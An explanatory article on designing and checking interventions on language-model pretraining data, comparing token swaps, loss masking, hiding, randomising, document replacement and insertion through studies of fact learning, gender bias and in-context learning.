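# Editing Tokens or Removing Documents: Choosing and Checking Interventions on Pretraining Data

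## What it means to intervene on pretraining data

In an intervention on pretraining data, researchers change some of the text a language model learns from, train a model on the changed version, and compare it with a model trained on the original. If nothing else differed between the training runs, the change in the text caused any difference in the models' behaviour. Researchers have used such experiments to study how models learn facts and grammar, and why they associate some professions with men and others with women. Developers also change pretraining text to keep models from acquiring knowledge that someone could misuse.

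The main design decision is what to change and how much. A researcher can alter single words or remove whole documents, and this choice affects how large the result is and how easy it is to interpret.

### Pretraining, tokens and checkpoints

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of building a language model. A program cuts the text into tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. The model reads the text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After each small batch of text, an optimiser (the algorithm that does the learning) adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens that did come next become slightly more probable. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one such step as:

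new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch

The loss measures how badly the model predicted the batch, and the gradient gives the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Recent models typically make a single pass through their data, so they train on most text only once.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through this process. Researchers who also have the optimiser's internal state from that moment can resume training from there. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the base training of their 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days, most of it on 1,024 graphics processors, with 5.5 trillion tokens in the initial phase alone. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat for every hypothesis about the data. Resuming from a checkpoint and retraining over a short stretch of text takes far less compute,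 but it requires the checkpoints and the text in its original order, which most developers keep private. Olmo 3's developers released both. An earlier release, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), covers 16 models trained on the same public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each.

### Why corpus counts do not show cause

If a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", a search of its training text would find many documents that contain both "France" and "Paris". Researchers call this cooccurrence, and across large sets of facts it correlates strongly with whether models answer correctly. The correlation alone does not show that cooccurrence taught the model the fact.

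Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) object in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* that such counts establish only a correlation. Paris and France appear together so often partly because Paris is the capital. That fact also leads people to write sentences that state it, sentences that assume it, and many travel guides and match reports that mention both places for other reasons. The numbers of these texts rise and fall together, so a count of one kind also roughly measures the others.

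The paper distinguishes three things a model might have learned when it fills the gap in "Paris is the capital of ...". It might have memorised the sentence. It might supply the country that most often accompanies the phrase "is the capital of", regardless of the city. Or it might supply the country that most often accompanies "Paris", regardless of the phrase. All three could produce "France", but they can produce different answers to other questions. For example, a model that relies on which city most often accompanies a name would wrongly answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, because Chicago is the city that cooccurs most with his name in the training text.

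The classic way to settle such a question is to retrain on text with altered cooccurrence and measure the effect. Elazar and colleagues considered this highly impractical for large models, so they estimated the effects from existing data. They drew a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which, and used it to decide which confounds to adjust for. Such estimates depend on the graph being right. Retraining depends less on such assumptions because the researcher sets the text directly, although a clumsy change to the text can introduce new confounds.

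### Select, match, modify

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) combines the methods of earlier retraining experiments into a general recipe. The recipe requires a model with checkpoints, its pretraining text in training order, a set of test questions with correct answers, and a metric F that turns the model's behaviour on a question into a number. F might measure whether the model ranks the correct answer first, or how much probability it gives that answer.

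The first stage is to select target items, the questions on which the model shows the behaviour under study at some checkpoint. In a study of fact learning, the France question qualifies if the model answers it wrongly at every earlier checkpoint and correctly from this one up to a fixed later point. Requiring the answer to stay correct reduces the risk of including lucky guesses. Nadkarni and colleagues set the later point at 10,000 training steps for a model of one billion parameters and 30,000 for one of seven billion. The text to change is the stretch the model trained on just before the chosen checkpoint. Other things being equal, a checkpoint with many target items is better, because a larger sample makes a real effect easier to detect.

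A matching rule then decides which documents in that stretch are relevant. A document is relevant if it matches at least one target item. For facts, the simplest rule is cooccurrence, so every document containing both "Paris" and "France" matches the France question. This rule is crude because a hotel review can name both places without mentioning capitals, and a document about "the French capital" can convey the fact without using the word "France". Better rules take more compute, which matters because a stretch between checkpoints can hold several million documents.

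In the third stage, the researcher modifies the matched documents, leaves the others alone, and retrains from the earlier checkpoint with the same optimiser state, learning rate and document order. The hypothesis determines which modifications are adequate. If the claim is that the model learned the answer from documents in which Paris and France cooccur, any change that removes the cooccurrence will test it, whether the researcher edits a few tokens or replaces the whole document with one that lacks the pair. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents in their studies of facts and swapped pronouns in their study of gender bias, and in each case behaviour moved in the predicted direction.

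An experiment that starts from a checkpoint measures what one stretch of text contributed, given everything the model had already been trained on. It therefore does not measure how the model would have turned out if Paris and France had never appeared together anywhere in the corpus.

### The causal effect

The causal effect of an intervention is a difference between two models on the same target items:

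effect = F(model trained on changed data) − F(model trained on original data)

Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 capital-city questions correctly, and the model trained on the changed text answers 70 correctly. If F is accuracy, the effect is −20 percentage points. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so using the probability of the correct answer as F would also detect cases where the model assigns "Paris" a lower probability but still ranks it first.

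The sign of the effect depends on convention. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines its effect in the opposite direction, as performance on an example when the training set includes it minus performance when it does not, each averaged over many models trained on random subsets of the data. Text that helped the model gives a positive number under that definition, while removing it gives a negative number under the one used here.

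Statisticians call the outcome that did not happen the counterfactual. We cannot observe a patient who took a drug as they would have been without it, and Lesci and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a model that has already trained on a given text. Retraining from a saved checkpoint comes unusually close to solving this problem, because the researcher can restore the earlier state and train the model without the text. However, Nadkarni and colleagues got slightly different models when they repeated the same stretch of training exactly, so they averaged over several runs.

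Nadkarni and colleagues state that their definition does not require the changed property to be the only cause of the behaviour, or the behaviour to disappear when that property is removed. In the invented example above, cooccurrence is a cause, but the 70 answers that remain correct must depend on something else. The model may have been trained on the pair in earlier text, or it may have inferred the connection from several documents that each supply one link.

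An effect near zero therefore does not show that the text had no influence. If earlier documents had already taught the model that Paris is the capital, removing later ones could have no effect, even though they would have been enough to teach it on their own. This problem is especially likely with well-known facts because so much text repeats them. Nadkarni and colleagues reduce the problem, but do not remove it, by selecting items that the model first gets right at the end of the altered stretch.

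In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) document such indirect routes for grammar. They set aside the sentences that their filters identified as direct examples of a grammatical pattern. From the rest, they removed the 60,000 that a gradient-based estimate ranked as most influential, then retrained with the same starting parameters and data order. For all 15 patterns, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 similar sentences chosen at random. A researcher who deleted only the direct examples would miss this part of the cause.

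### The trade-off

Nadkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off between small and large changes. Token-level interventions let researchers study more precise relationships between data and behaviour, but they "may be too small to have an effect". Removing large sets of documents is more likely to alter behaviour, but it introduces confounds, including altered token frequencies and domain shift (a change in the mix of subjects, genres or sources).

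In the France example, suppose a researcher hides the word "France" wherever it shares a document with "Paris". The rest of each document stays, so a fall in accuracy is fairly direct evidence that the pairing of the two names mattered. But the model may still learn the answer from the documents' mentions of the Seine, the French president and the Louvre. If the researcher instead removes all of those documents, this takes out the sentence about the capital and also a good deal of text about French history, cookery and football. Accuracy on the France question may then fall because the pairing is gone or because the model was trained on less text about Europe, and the researcher cannot tell which from this comparison alone.

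Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Under the Influence* when they tried to isolate individual facts. They removed every sentence that contained both names in a fact. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus. They left more frequent names, such as France, in place because deleting every mention would have removed a large share of the corpus and shifted its overall distribution.

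### Granularity and dose

A researcher can set the granularity and dose of an intervention separately, though the trade-off as usually stated treats them as one. Granularity is the unit edited, from tokens at the finest level to sentences and then documents. An even coarser intervention changes the proportions of whole sources such as books, code and forums. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats this as an intervention on the training distribution. Dose is the share of the text that the intervention changes.

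Interventions that edit individual tokens can still change a large share of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model by filtering individual tokens, and varied the share filtered from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The table compares this range with the amounts used in experiments at other granularities.

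| Intervention | Unit edited | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping pronouns in documents that mention certain professions (Nadkarni and colleagues) | Token | 0.6% of tokens, spread over 12.1% of documents |
| Filtering medical text (Rathi and Radford) | Token | 3% to 50% of tokens |
| Removing influential sentences (Dai and colleagues) | Sentence | About 2.5% of sentences |
| Replacing documents that contain both names of a fact (Nadkarni and colleagues, smallest case) | Document | 1.0% of tokens, 0.5% of documents |
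| Replacing documents that contain either name (Nadkarni and colleagues, largest case) | Document | 53.4% of tokens, 43.7% of documents |

The pronoun swap and the smallest document replacement changed a similar share of tokens, even though the first edited single words and the second replaced whole documents. The largest token filtering and document replacement interventions each affected about half the text. The common claim that token edits are weak therefore applies mainly to edits that affect a small share of the text.

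Large interventions introduce confounds whether they edit tokens or remove documents. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced named entities throughout a corpus with placeholders, so a sentence about Paris and France lost both names but kept its structure. They estimate that the software caught about 87% of the mentions. The resulting models could recall almost no facts unless the prompt supplied them. This strong token-level intervention also changed the frequency of nearly every name in the training text.

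The percentage of data changed means little without saying what it is a percentage of. The pronoun swap changed a tiny share of tokens but a substantial share of documents. In the smallest document replacement, 0.5% of documents held 1.0% of the tokens, so the matched documents were about twice the average length. This is unsurprising, since a longer document is more likely to contain two particular names. The shares from Nadkarni and colleagues also refer to one short stretch of training, as little as 150 steps, while Dai and colleagues changed a whole corpus that their models then trained on 40 times. Changing 1% of the data therefore affects a far smaller part of a model's total training in the first case than in the second.

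### Explaining a behaviour and preventing one

Nadkarni, Sindlinger, Dai and their colleagues change training text to explain something, while Rathi and Radford change it to prevent something. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) is also about prevention. It studies filtering as a way to try to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models whose parameters anyone can download. The operation is the same in all these studies, but explanation and prevention call for different standards of success.

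An intervention meant to prevent a capability succeeds if it reduces that capability and preserves the others. Rathi and Radford therefore measure how badly their models predict medical text and how well they still predict text from biology, a closely related subject. They use medicine as a stand-in because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. If the filter also catches hospital memoirs and advertisements for cough syrup, it does little harm as long as the model remains good at everything else. In an experiment meant to explain what medical text contributes to a model, this extra filtering is a confound, because it could also have contributed to any change in the model.

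The size of the effect also matters differently to researchers and developers. A five-point drop after a precise edit can be good evidence about a cause if it clearly exceeds the variation between repeated runs, but it would be close to useless as a safeguard. A developer who wanted a model not to know the French capital could remove every document that mentions Paris or France, confirm that the model no longer knows the answer, and stop there. A researcher asking how the model learned the answer could conclude from the same run only that the source was somewhere in the removed text.

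## Choosing the operation: swap, mask, randomise, replace, delete or insert

Once a matching rule has picked out the relevant documents, the researcher must choose how to change them. Some operations change the words in the model's input, while others change only the words it learns to predict or how much text it trains on. These differences affect what a result can show.

### The two roles of a token

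Every token in ordinary pretraining plays two roles. The model learns to predict it from the text before it, and then reads it as context when predicting the text after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the target role and the context role. They write the training loss in a form that keeps the two apart:

loss = sum over all positions i of −log p(target token i | context tokens before i)

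Here p is the probability the model gives to the target token. In ordinary training, the targets and the context come from the same text. An intervention can change the targets, the context or both, and can also drop some positions from the sum.

The table applies each operation to the invented passage "The capital of France is Paris. Millions visit the Louvre there." Each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, so the passage has 13 tokens. The token-level operations all edit "Paris" because it is the answer to the test question. The symbol ■ stands for a special placeholder token.

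| Operation | Text the model reads | What it learns to predict | Tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The capital of France is Paris. Millions visit the Louvre there. | Every token | 13 |
| Swap a word | The capital of France is Madrid. Millions visit the Louvre there. | Every token, including "Madrid" | 13 |
| Mask the loss | The capital of France is Paris. Millions visit the Louvre there. | Every token except "Paris" | 12 |
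| Hide a token | The capital of France is ■. Millions visit the Louvre there. | Every token except ■ | 12 |
| Randomise a token | The capital of France is teaspoon. Millions visit the Louvre there. | Every token, including "teaspoon" | 13 |
| Replace the document | Mix the butter and sugar, then add two eggs and stir. | Every token of the recipe | 13 |
| Delete the document | Nothing; the next document moves up | Nothing from this passage | 0 |
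| Insert a document | The original passage, then a new document: Paris lies in northern France. | Every token of both | 19, unless other text makes way |

### Swapping words

A swap changes a word in both roles and leaves the text fluent. It also preserves the document's length if the new word takes up as many tokens as the old one. Yuan and colleagues ensured this in one of their experiments by accepting only replacement words that encode as a single token. Without such a check, swapping a common name for a rarer one can shift the position of all the text after it.

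Swapping a word removes evidence for one answer and adds evidence for another. In the table, the edited passage supports the answer "Madrid" instead of "Paris". If accuracy on the France question falls, the cause may be the missing evidence for the right answer or the added evidence for a wrong one. Researchers testing whether the original passage taught the fact should therefore prefer an operation that only removes evidence. The added evidence is useful when the aim is to weaken or reverse an association.

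Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and its mid-training data, the text for a shorter stage that follows the main part of pretraining. In that data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written texts that work through a problem. The researchers swapped "okay" for "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token mixture and retrained from the same checkpoint with the same recipe, data order and random seed. After retraining, "chicken" cued the model to reason.

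"Okay" also still worked as a cue, although the retraining text no longer contained it, perhaps because the model already responded to the word before mid-training began. To change this, Wang and colleagues had to give the word a new use by replacing the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a question.

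#### Counterfactual data augmentation

Gender bias researchers have worked out the practical problems of word swapping in most detail. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation. They copy every training example, use a dictionary of gendered pairs such as he/she and actor/actress to swap each gendered word in the copy for its partner, and train on the originals and copies together. A sentence about a doctor who is late then appears once with "he" and once with "she", so the pronoun no longer helps to predict the profession.

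The simplest version swaps every word on the list and produces bad grammar, because some English pronouns have more than one counterpart. "Her" should become "his" in "her teacher" but "him" in "proud of her". Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags to tell the two apart. In the other direction, "his" can become "her" or "hers". Nadkarni and colleagues used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical function of each word, to change "his book" to "her book" and "the book was his" to "the book was hers".

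Names are harder to handle. A mechanical swap turns Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth, so Lu and colleagues leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) object in *It's All in the Name* that this exception can strengthen the bias. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy keeps both "Tom" and "he", so the model trains twice on the link between men and executives.

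Their solution is to swap first names as well. Using United States Social Security records, they paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender, matching on both frequency and how strongly the name indicates gender. Matching on frequency alone might have paired John with Taylor, a name that men and women share, in which case some male Taylors would have become Johns. Matching on gender alone might have paired James with the much rarer Sybil. After the swap, Sybil would appear mostly in sentences that used to be about James, so it would function as a male name. To handle names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose and Mark, they used software that recognises names in context.

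Hall Maudslay and colleagues also object to the copying. Unlike in natural text, almost every word in a doubled corpus occurs an even number of times, and no word occurs just once. They propose counterfactual data substitution, which edits the text in place and applies the swap to each document with a probability of one half. Each document stays internally consistent because its gendered words change together or not at all. They developed the method for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, but it has another advantage for pretraining experiments because it keeps the amount of text about the same. Augmentation doubles the text, so a comparison with the original run would mix the effect of the swap with the effect of more training.

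### Masking and hiding tokens

Loss masking leaves the text unchanged. The researcher supplies a list of positions, and the training program excludes the model's predictions at those positions from the loss. In the example, the model is not trained to produce "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

However, the word is still in the model's context. When the model later predicts "Louvre", the optimiser adjusts the parameters so that "Paris" helps with that prediction. The model can therefore learn a good deal about Paris without being trained to produce the name. Rathi and Radford recognise in their work on medical text that masking gives the model coherent context for the words it should learn, but may also let it form useful internal representations of the words it should not.

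Word order matters for the same reason. If the passage had read "Paris is the capital of France", masking "Paris" would still have let the model learn to predict "France" from it. To keep the pairing out of the training targets, a researcher has to mask whichever name comes second.

Yuan and colleagues tested how much harm wrong tokens still do after their loss is masked. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in a corpus with wrong but plausible words, chosen by a small language model to fit the preceding text, and then masked the loss at exactly those positions. Masking undid none of the damage. On clean text, one masked model predicted slightly worse than its unmasked counterpart, and another did about equally well. The mask also removed a tenth of the training targets, which could have hidden a small benefit. But when the researchers kept the loss and instead added an input signal marking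 the wrong words as unreliable, the models recovered about 40% of the damage. Much of the harm had come from the wrong words' role as context for later predictions, which masking the loss doesn't change.

Some researchers want a model to respond to a token without learning to write it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that were trained to do this. An invented token appeared throughout their mid-training text, and the loss was masked wherever that token was the target. After later training on risky advice, the masked model behaved more safely than a model that differed only in lacking the mask, for reasons that remain unclear.

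Hiding removes the word both as context and as a prediction target. Rathi and Radford replace each unwanted token with a special placeholder and mask the loss on the placeholder too. Without that mask, the model would learn to predict the placeholder after "The capital of France is". Each hidden token gets its own placeholder, so the other tokens in the document keep their positions.

Hiding words makes the text less coherent. The model has to predict "Millions visit the Louvre there" without the place name that "there" refers to, and it trains on a symbol that will not appear in normal use. Clues such as the Louvre also remain in the surrounding text. Hiding therefore suits a hypothesis about specific words, such as the claim that the model learns from "France" and "Paris" appearing together. To test a claim about everything a document conveys, the researcher would have to hide so much that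 replacing the document might be simpler.

### Randomising tokens

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) hypothesised that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, comes from pairs of phrases that follow a similar template within the same stretch of pretraining text. To break up such a pair, they replaced the last token of the second phrase with one drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

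They chose random tokens over a mask because they were continuing to train GPT-2 models that could already learn in context, since training new ones was too expensive. A mask would have made training ignore the paired phrases, leaving this ability in place. Random endings make the template a poor predictor of the next word, so training pushes the model to unlearn it. Randomising is therefore a stronger operation than masking when the model has already learned the behaviour under study.

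Random tokens also add noise. Yuan and colleagues measured the loss of a normally trained GPT-2 model at 128 positions. It averaged 4.0 on the original tokens and 17.4 on random replacements. A uniform guess over the 50,257-token vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8, so the model assigned the random tokens far less probability than uniform guessing would. Training on them teaches the model to predict arbitrary words, and the same words interfere with its predictions when it uses them as context. Yuan and colleagues separated these effects by placing random tokens only among the targets or only in the context. Both did damage, but random targets did more.

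A fall in accuracy after randomising could come from the lost pattern or from general harm to the model. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by also training models on text with the same number of random tokens in randomly chosen places.

Choosing a more plausible wrong word does not avoid the problem. When Yuan and colleagues used replacements that fitted the preceding text, the overall damage was similar, but more of it came from the replacements serving as context for later words. The same applies to swaps. "Madrid" is easier to predict than "teaspoon", but it may mislead the model more about the words that follow.

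### Deleting and replacing documents

Deleting a document affects text well beyond the document itself. Pretraining programs usually join documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of a fixed length. If each sequence holds 2,048 tokens and a researcher deletes a 500-token document near the start, all later text moves 500 tokens earlier. Every later sequence then has different boundaries, which split other documents in different places and slightly change the text in each batch. If the program shuffles the sequences, a change in their number can produce an entirely different order, even with the same random seed.

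Deletion also leaves less text to train on. The researcher can let the run end early, which gives the changed model less training, or keep the same number of steps and fill the space with later text, which adds documents that the original run had not reached. This hardly matters for a single document, but if the deleted documents make up a tenth of the text, either choice is a confound.

These problems disappear when both models train on the shortened corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models to study memorisation, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with additions. Before training either model, they deleted 7,540 documents (less than 0.002% of the total) that overlapped with the planned additions. Since neither model saw those documents, the deletion could not account for a difference between the two.

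When the intervention is to remove documents, replacing each one with another of the same length avoids most of the disruption. Nadkarni and colleagues did this in their studies of facts. For every matched document in the stretch they were about to retrain, they looked for an unrelated document with the same number of tokens in the following stretch, and wrote its tokens over the original. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly the same token count. The others were slightly too long, so the researchers moved the rest of that sequence to the right and cut off the overflow at its end, which left the other sequences in place.

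Another advantage of taking the replacements from the following stretch was that the model did not train on them twice, because retraining stopped before that stretch began. Nadkarni and colleagues also ran the procedure in reverse to make the model learn facts earlier. They moved matching documents from the following stretch to an earlier point, where they overwrote unrelated ones.

Equal length controls the amount and order of training, but not its content. In the table, 13 tokens about baking replace 13 tokens about France, and a real replacement can differ from the original just as much. The researcher can limit this difference by choosing a replacement on a similar subject, such as a passage about Madrid and Spain, which would remove the pairing of Paris and France but keep the subject of capital cities. The researcher also has to check that the new document is unrelated to the target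 items. For multiple-choice questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used a search method to score documents for relevance, then replaced the highest-scoring ones with the lowest-scoring ones of matching length.

### Inserting text

Removing a piece of text tests whether it contributed to what a model learned, while inserting one tests whether the model can learn something from it. Insertion is useful when the original corpus contains too many sources to remove, as it does for the link between Paris and France. The researcher can invent a person, add a biography, and be fairly sure that the model hasn't learned those details from an earlier document.

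Wei and colleagues inserted such biographies, along with book passages, test questions and other material. For each insertion, they picked a training sequence and placed the new text between two of its documents, with end-of-document markers around it. They then trimmed the sequence to its original length without cutting the new text. No sequence received more than one insertion. The model therefore trains on the added text as an ordinary document, and the other sequences are unchanged.

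Because of the trimming, each insertion displaces a similar amount of ordinary text. Wei and colleagues inserted 79.9 million tokens across 818,000 sequences, about 98 tokens in each. This was 0.08% of their 100-billion-token corpus, and they found no loss of general ability in the resulting models. A larger insertion would begin to resemble document replacement, and researchers would likewise need to ask what the displaced text had contributed.

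They also decided at random how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times. The texts that never appeared serve as a baseline for the rest. Because the assignment was random, a text's difficulty, for example, has no systematic connection with how often the model trained on it.

### Editing text that is already tokenised

Making these changes in the original text of a corpus is often inconvenient. Before training, a program converts the text into a long list of numbers, one for each token. Editing the text and converting it again can take more than a day for a corpus of 500 billion tokens, even if only a few documents have changed. Khan, Godbole and colleagues (2025) add in *TokenSmith* that an earlier study that worked this way could not control the order of the unchanged documents from one run to the next. Other researchers have rewritten their training software to inject new text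 at the right moment, which takes expert knowledge and can slow training.

TokenSmith is an open-source tool that edits the list of numbers directly. It grew out of the scripts Wei and colleagues wrote for their insertions. It works with the file format shared by Megatron-LM, a widely used training program, and several programs based on it. In this format, one file holds all the tokens back to back, and a second records the length and position of each sequence and which document it belongs to. The tool can search the tokens for a phrase, show the data used at a given training step, and change individual sequences. In a test on a corpus of a million documents, Khan and colleagues inserted a sentence at 100 random positions in less than half a second.

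Edits that preserve length are the easiest to make in such a file. Swapping, hiding or randomising a single token only means overwriting one number, and a length-matched document swap means overwriting a block of them. Loss masking doesn't change the numbers, so the researcher has to store the masked positions separately and use a training program that can leave them out of the loss.

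## When editing a few tokens is enough to change behaviour

A token-level intervention is useful only if it changes the model's behaviour measurably. Experiments on gender bias and in-context learning have achieved this. A more recent experiment changed a single passage in a whole training run, and the effect was clear at first but had faded by the end.

### Swapping pronouns in Pythia

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the pronouns in a model's training text affect which jobs it associates with men and women. They restarted four Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then trained each model on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This stretch was about 10,000 steps, or 7% of training. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a longer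 version that covered the last 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

The swap replaced "he" with "she" but left "she" unchanged, so the edited text had hardly any masculine pronouns rather than a balance of masculine and feminine ones.

The researchers measured bias with WinoBias, a benchmark whose sentences each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In their version, the model might read that a mover asked a librarian where the books were, and then choose whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian". The score is the share of questions where the model gives the stereotypical pronoun the higher probability. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

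The swap lowered this score at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite ones. Bias also fell at every size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping version of it. The fall was clearest in the larger models. However, CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues left open whether the models or the benchmark caused this. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell little, so the edit did little general damage.

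The WinoBias result has a weakness, because the possible answers are pronouns and the models had just trained on billions of tokens in which "him" hardly appeared. A model that had simply come to prefer "her" would give the stereotypical answer for librarians and the opposite answer for movers. On an even mix of such occupations it would score 0.5, the same as an unbiased model. This preference does not fully explain the largest model's score, which was below 0.5, but it could explain much of the change in the others.

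### A shorter swap in OLMo 2

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the same idea in a way that avoids this problem. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and asked the models which of the two professions in a WinoBias sentence the pronoun refers to. For example, if a developer argued with a designer because "she" did not like the design, the model must choose the developer or the designer, so a general preference for one pronoun does not favour either answer. Each sentence comes in two versions that differ only in the pronoun's gender. They measured bias as the model's accuracy on the versions that fit the stereotype minus its accuracy on those that go against it.

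The researchers targeted sentence pairs on which the model got the stereotypical version right and the other one wrong. They then searched a short stretch of training text for documents that mentioned the professions in these pairs, and changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender, whether or not it referred to the person with the job. They ran separate experiments for majority-male and majority-female professions, so some runs added feminine pronouns and others added masculine ones.

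| Model and professions | Steps retrained | Tokens changed | Documents changed | Target sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, majority-male | 500 | 0.6% | 12.1% | 82 |
| 1B, majority-female | 500 | 0.7% | 7.1% | 91 |
| 7B, majority-male | 150 | 0.4% | 7.7% | 29 |
| 7B, majority-female | 150 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 18 |

The swap reduced bias in all four experiments. It worked in both directions, so a general drift towards one gender would not explain the result. The size of each reduction is less certain, since one experiment had only 18 target pairs.

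These edits were also much shorter than the ones in Pythia, lasting 150 or 500 steps compared with about 10,000. They started early in training, at step 2,000 for the larger model and step 5,500 for the smaller one. OLMo 2 models improve fastest in the early stages, which may help explain why such short edits were enough.

Biderman and colleagues saw larger effects in larger models and suggested that larger models learn more complex relationships between pronouns and occupations. In OLMo 2, the smaller model changed more. But it also started with more bias, trained on edited text for more steps and had a larger share of its text changed, so the OLMo 2 results don't show how much size mattered.

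### Breaking up parallel phrases

Chen and colleagues suspected that in-context learning comes from phrases that share a template, so they had to edit a less obvious pattern. For example, a medical article might contain "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". If a model uses the earlier phrase to predict that the later one ends with a year, it is doing something similar to following an example.

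Matching exact words would miss most such pairs, so the researchers used a language model to find them. They reasoned that if two phrases follow the same pattern, training on one should make the other easier to predict. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, trained it for one step on the earlier phrase, and measured how much this changed its prediction of the last token in the later phrase:

strength = log p(last token | preceding words, after the step) − log p(last token | preceding words, before the step)

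If a training step on "mortality rates again in 2015" makes "2013" more probable after "infant mortality in", the strength is positive. A large value suggests that the phrases are parallel.

Testing every pair separately would have taken too much computation, so the researchers trained on groups of 128 earlier phrases at a time and scored the later phrases against the whole group. They also gave the later phrases at most a dozen tokens of context, to pinpoint which words formed the parallel. On a sample of 10,000 stretches of text, the grouped scores had a correlation of 0.71 with scores from training on each phrase separately. The phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average.

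The researchers then randomised the endings of the highest-scoring pairs. They tried noise rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, so their edits were far more extensive than the pronoun swaps in OLMo 2. They continued training four finished GPT-2 models, ranging from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the edited text, unedited text and the control text with randomly placed noise.

The researchers tested in-context learning on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of a list. Each prompt contained 64, 96 or 128 worked examples, and the score was accuracy above random guessing. The table shows how far this score fell relative to the models that continued training on unedited text, averaged over the four model sizes. It also includes two edits they used to narrow down the cause.

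| Tokens randomised | Relative fall in in-context learning |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant context but do not complete a parallel phrase | 17.5% |
| Ends of parallel phrases, leaving exact repetitions intact | 37.9% |
| Ends of all detected parallel phrases | 51.1% |

The position of the random tokens clearly mattered more than their number. However, the 1.5% figure is an average of quite different results. In the two largest models, random tokens in random places raised the score, from 38.6 to 42.6 points and from 38.7 to 41.2. Breaking up parallel phrases lowered the score to about 24 points in both, a relative fall of 37% to 38%. The fall was 52% in the second-smallest model and, based on the overall average, about 77% in the smallest, so the effect was proportionally weaker in the larger models.

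A low score could also mean the models had become worse at the tasks themselves. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained each model directly on 128 examples of each task. Models from the parallel-phrase runs and the random-token runs then performed almost equally well, with average accuracies of 62.4% and 62.1% at the largest size. The edit had therefore mainly damaged the models' ability to learn a task from the prompt.

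#### Did the pattern create the ability?

Since the GPT-2 models could already learn in context, the experiment shows that training against parallel phrases weakens this ability. It does not directly show that the ability came from those phrases. To test that, one would have to train a model from scratch.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing the training signal for exact repetition, the simplest kind of parallel phrase. They trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch and masked the loss on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already present in the context, which covered 31.7% of all tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model trained this way continued repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for a normally trained model and 93.5% for a model with the same number of tokens masked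 at random.

The masked model could still learn tasks that do not depend on copying, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after examples that pair other countries with their capitals. On 34 such tasks, it averaged 19.5% at the end of training, compared with the normal model's 20.6%. When the researchers removed examples that shared the correct answer, the masked model did better than the normal one, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Training on repetition therefore appears necessary for strong copying but not for in-context learning in general. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that parallel phrases matter even when they are not repetitions, but no one has tested those non-repeating phrases by training a comparable model from scratch.

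### Why these edits worked

The pronoun swaps in OLMo 2 changed few tokens, but they replaced every pronoun of the stereotypical gender in the matched documents. During that part of training, almost no documents contained both a majority-male profession and "he". Spreading the same number of swaps across ten times as much text would have left most of these pairings in place. Chen and colleagues changed only the parallel phrases with the highest scores.

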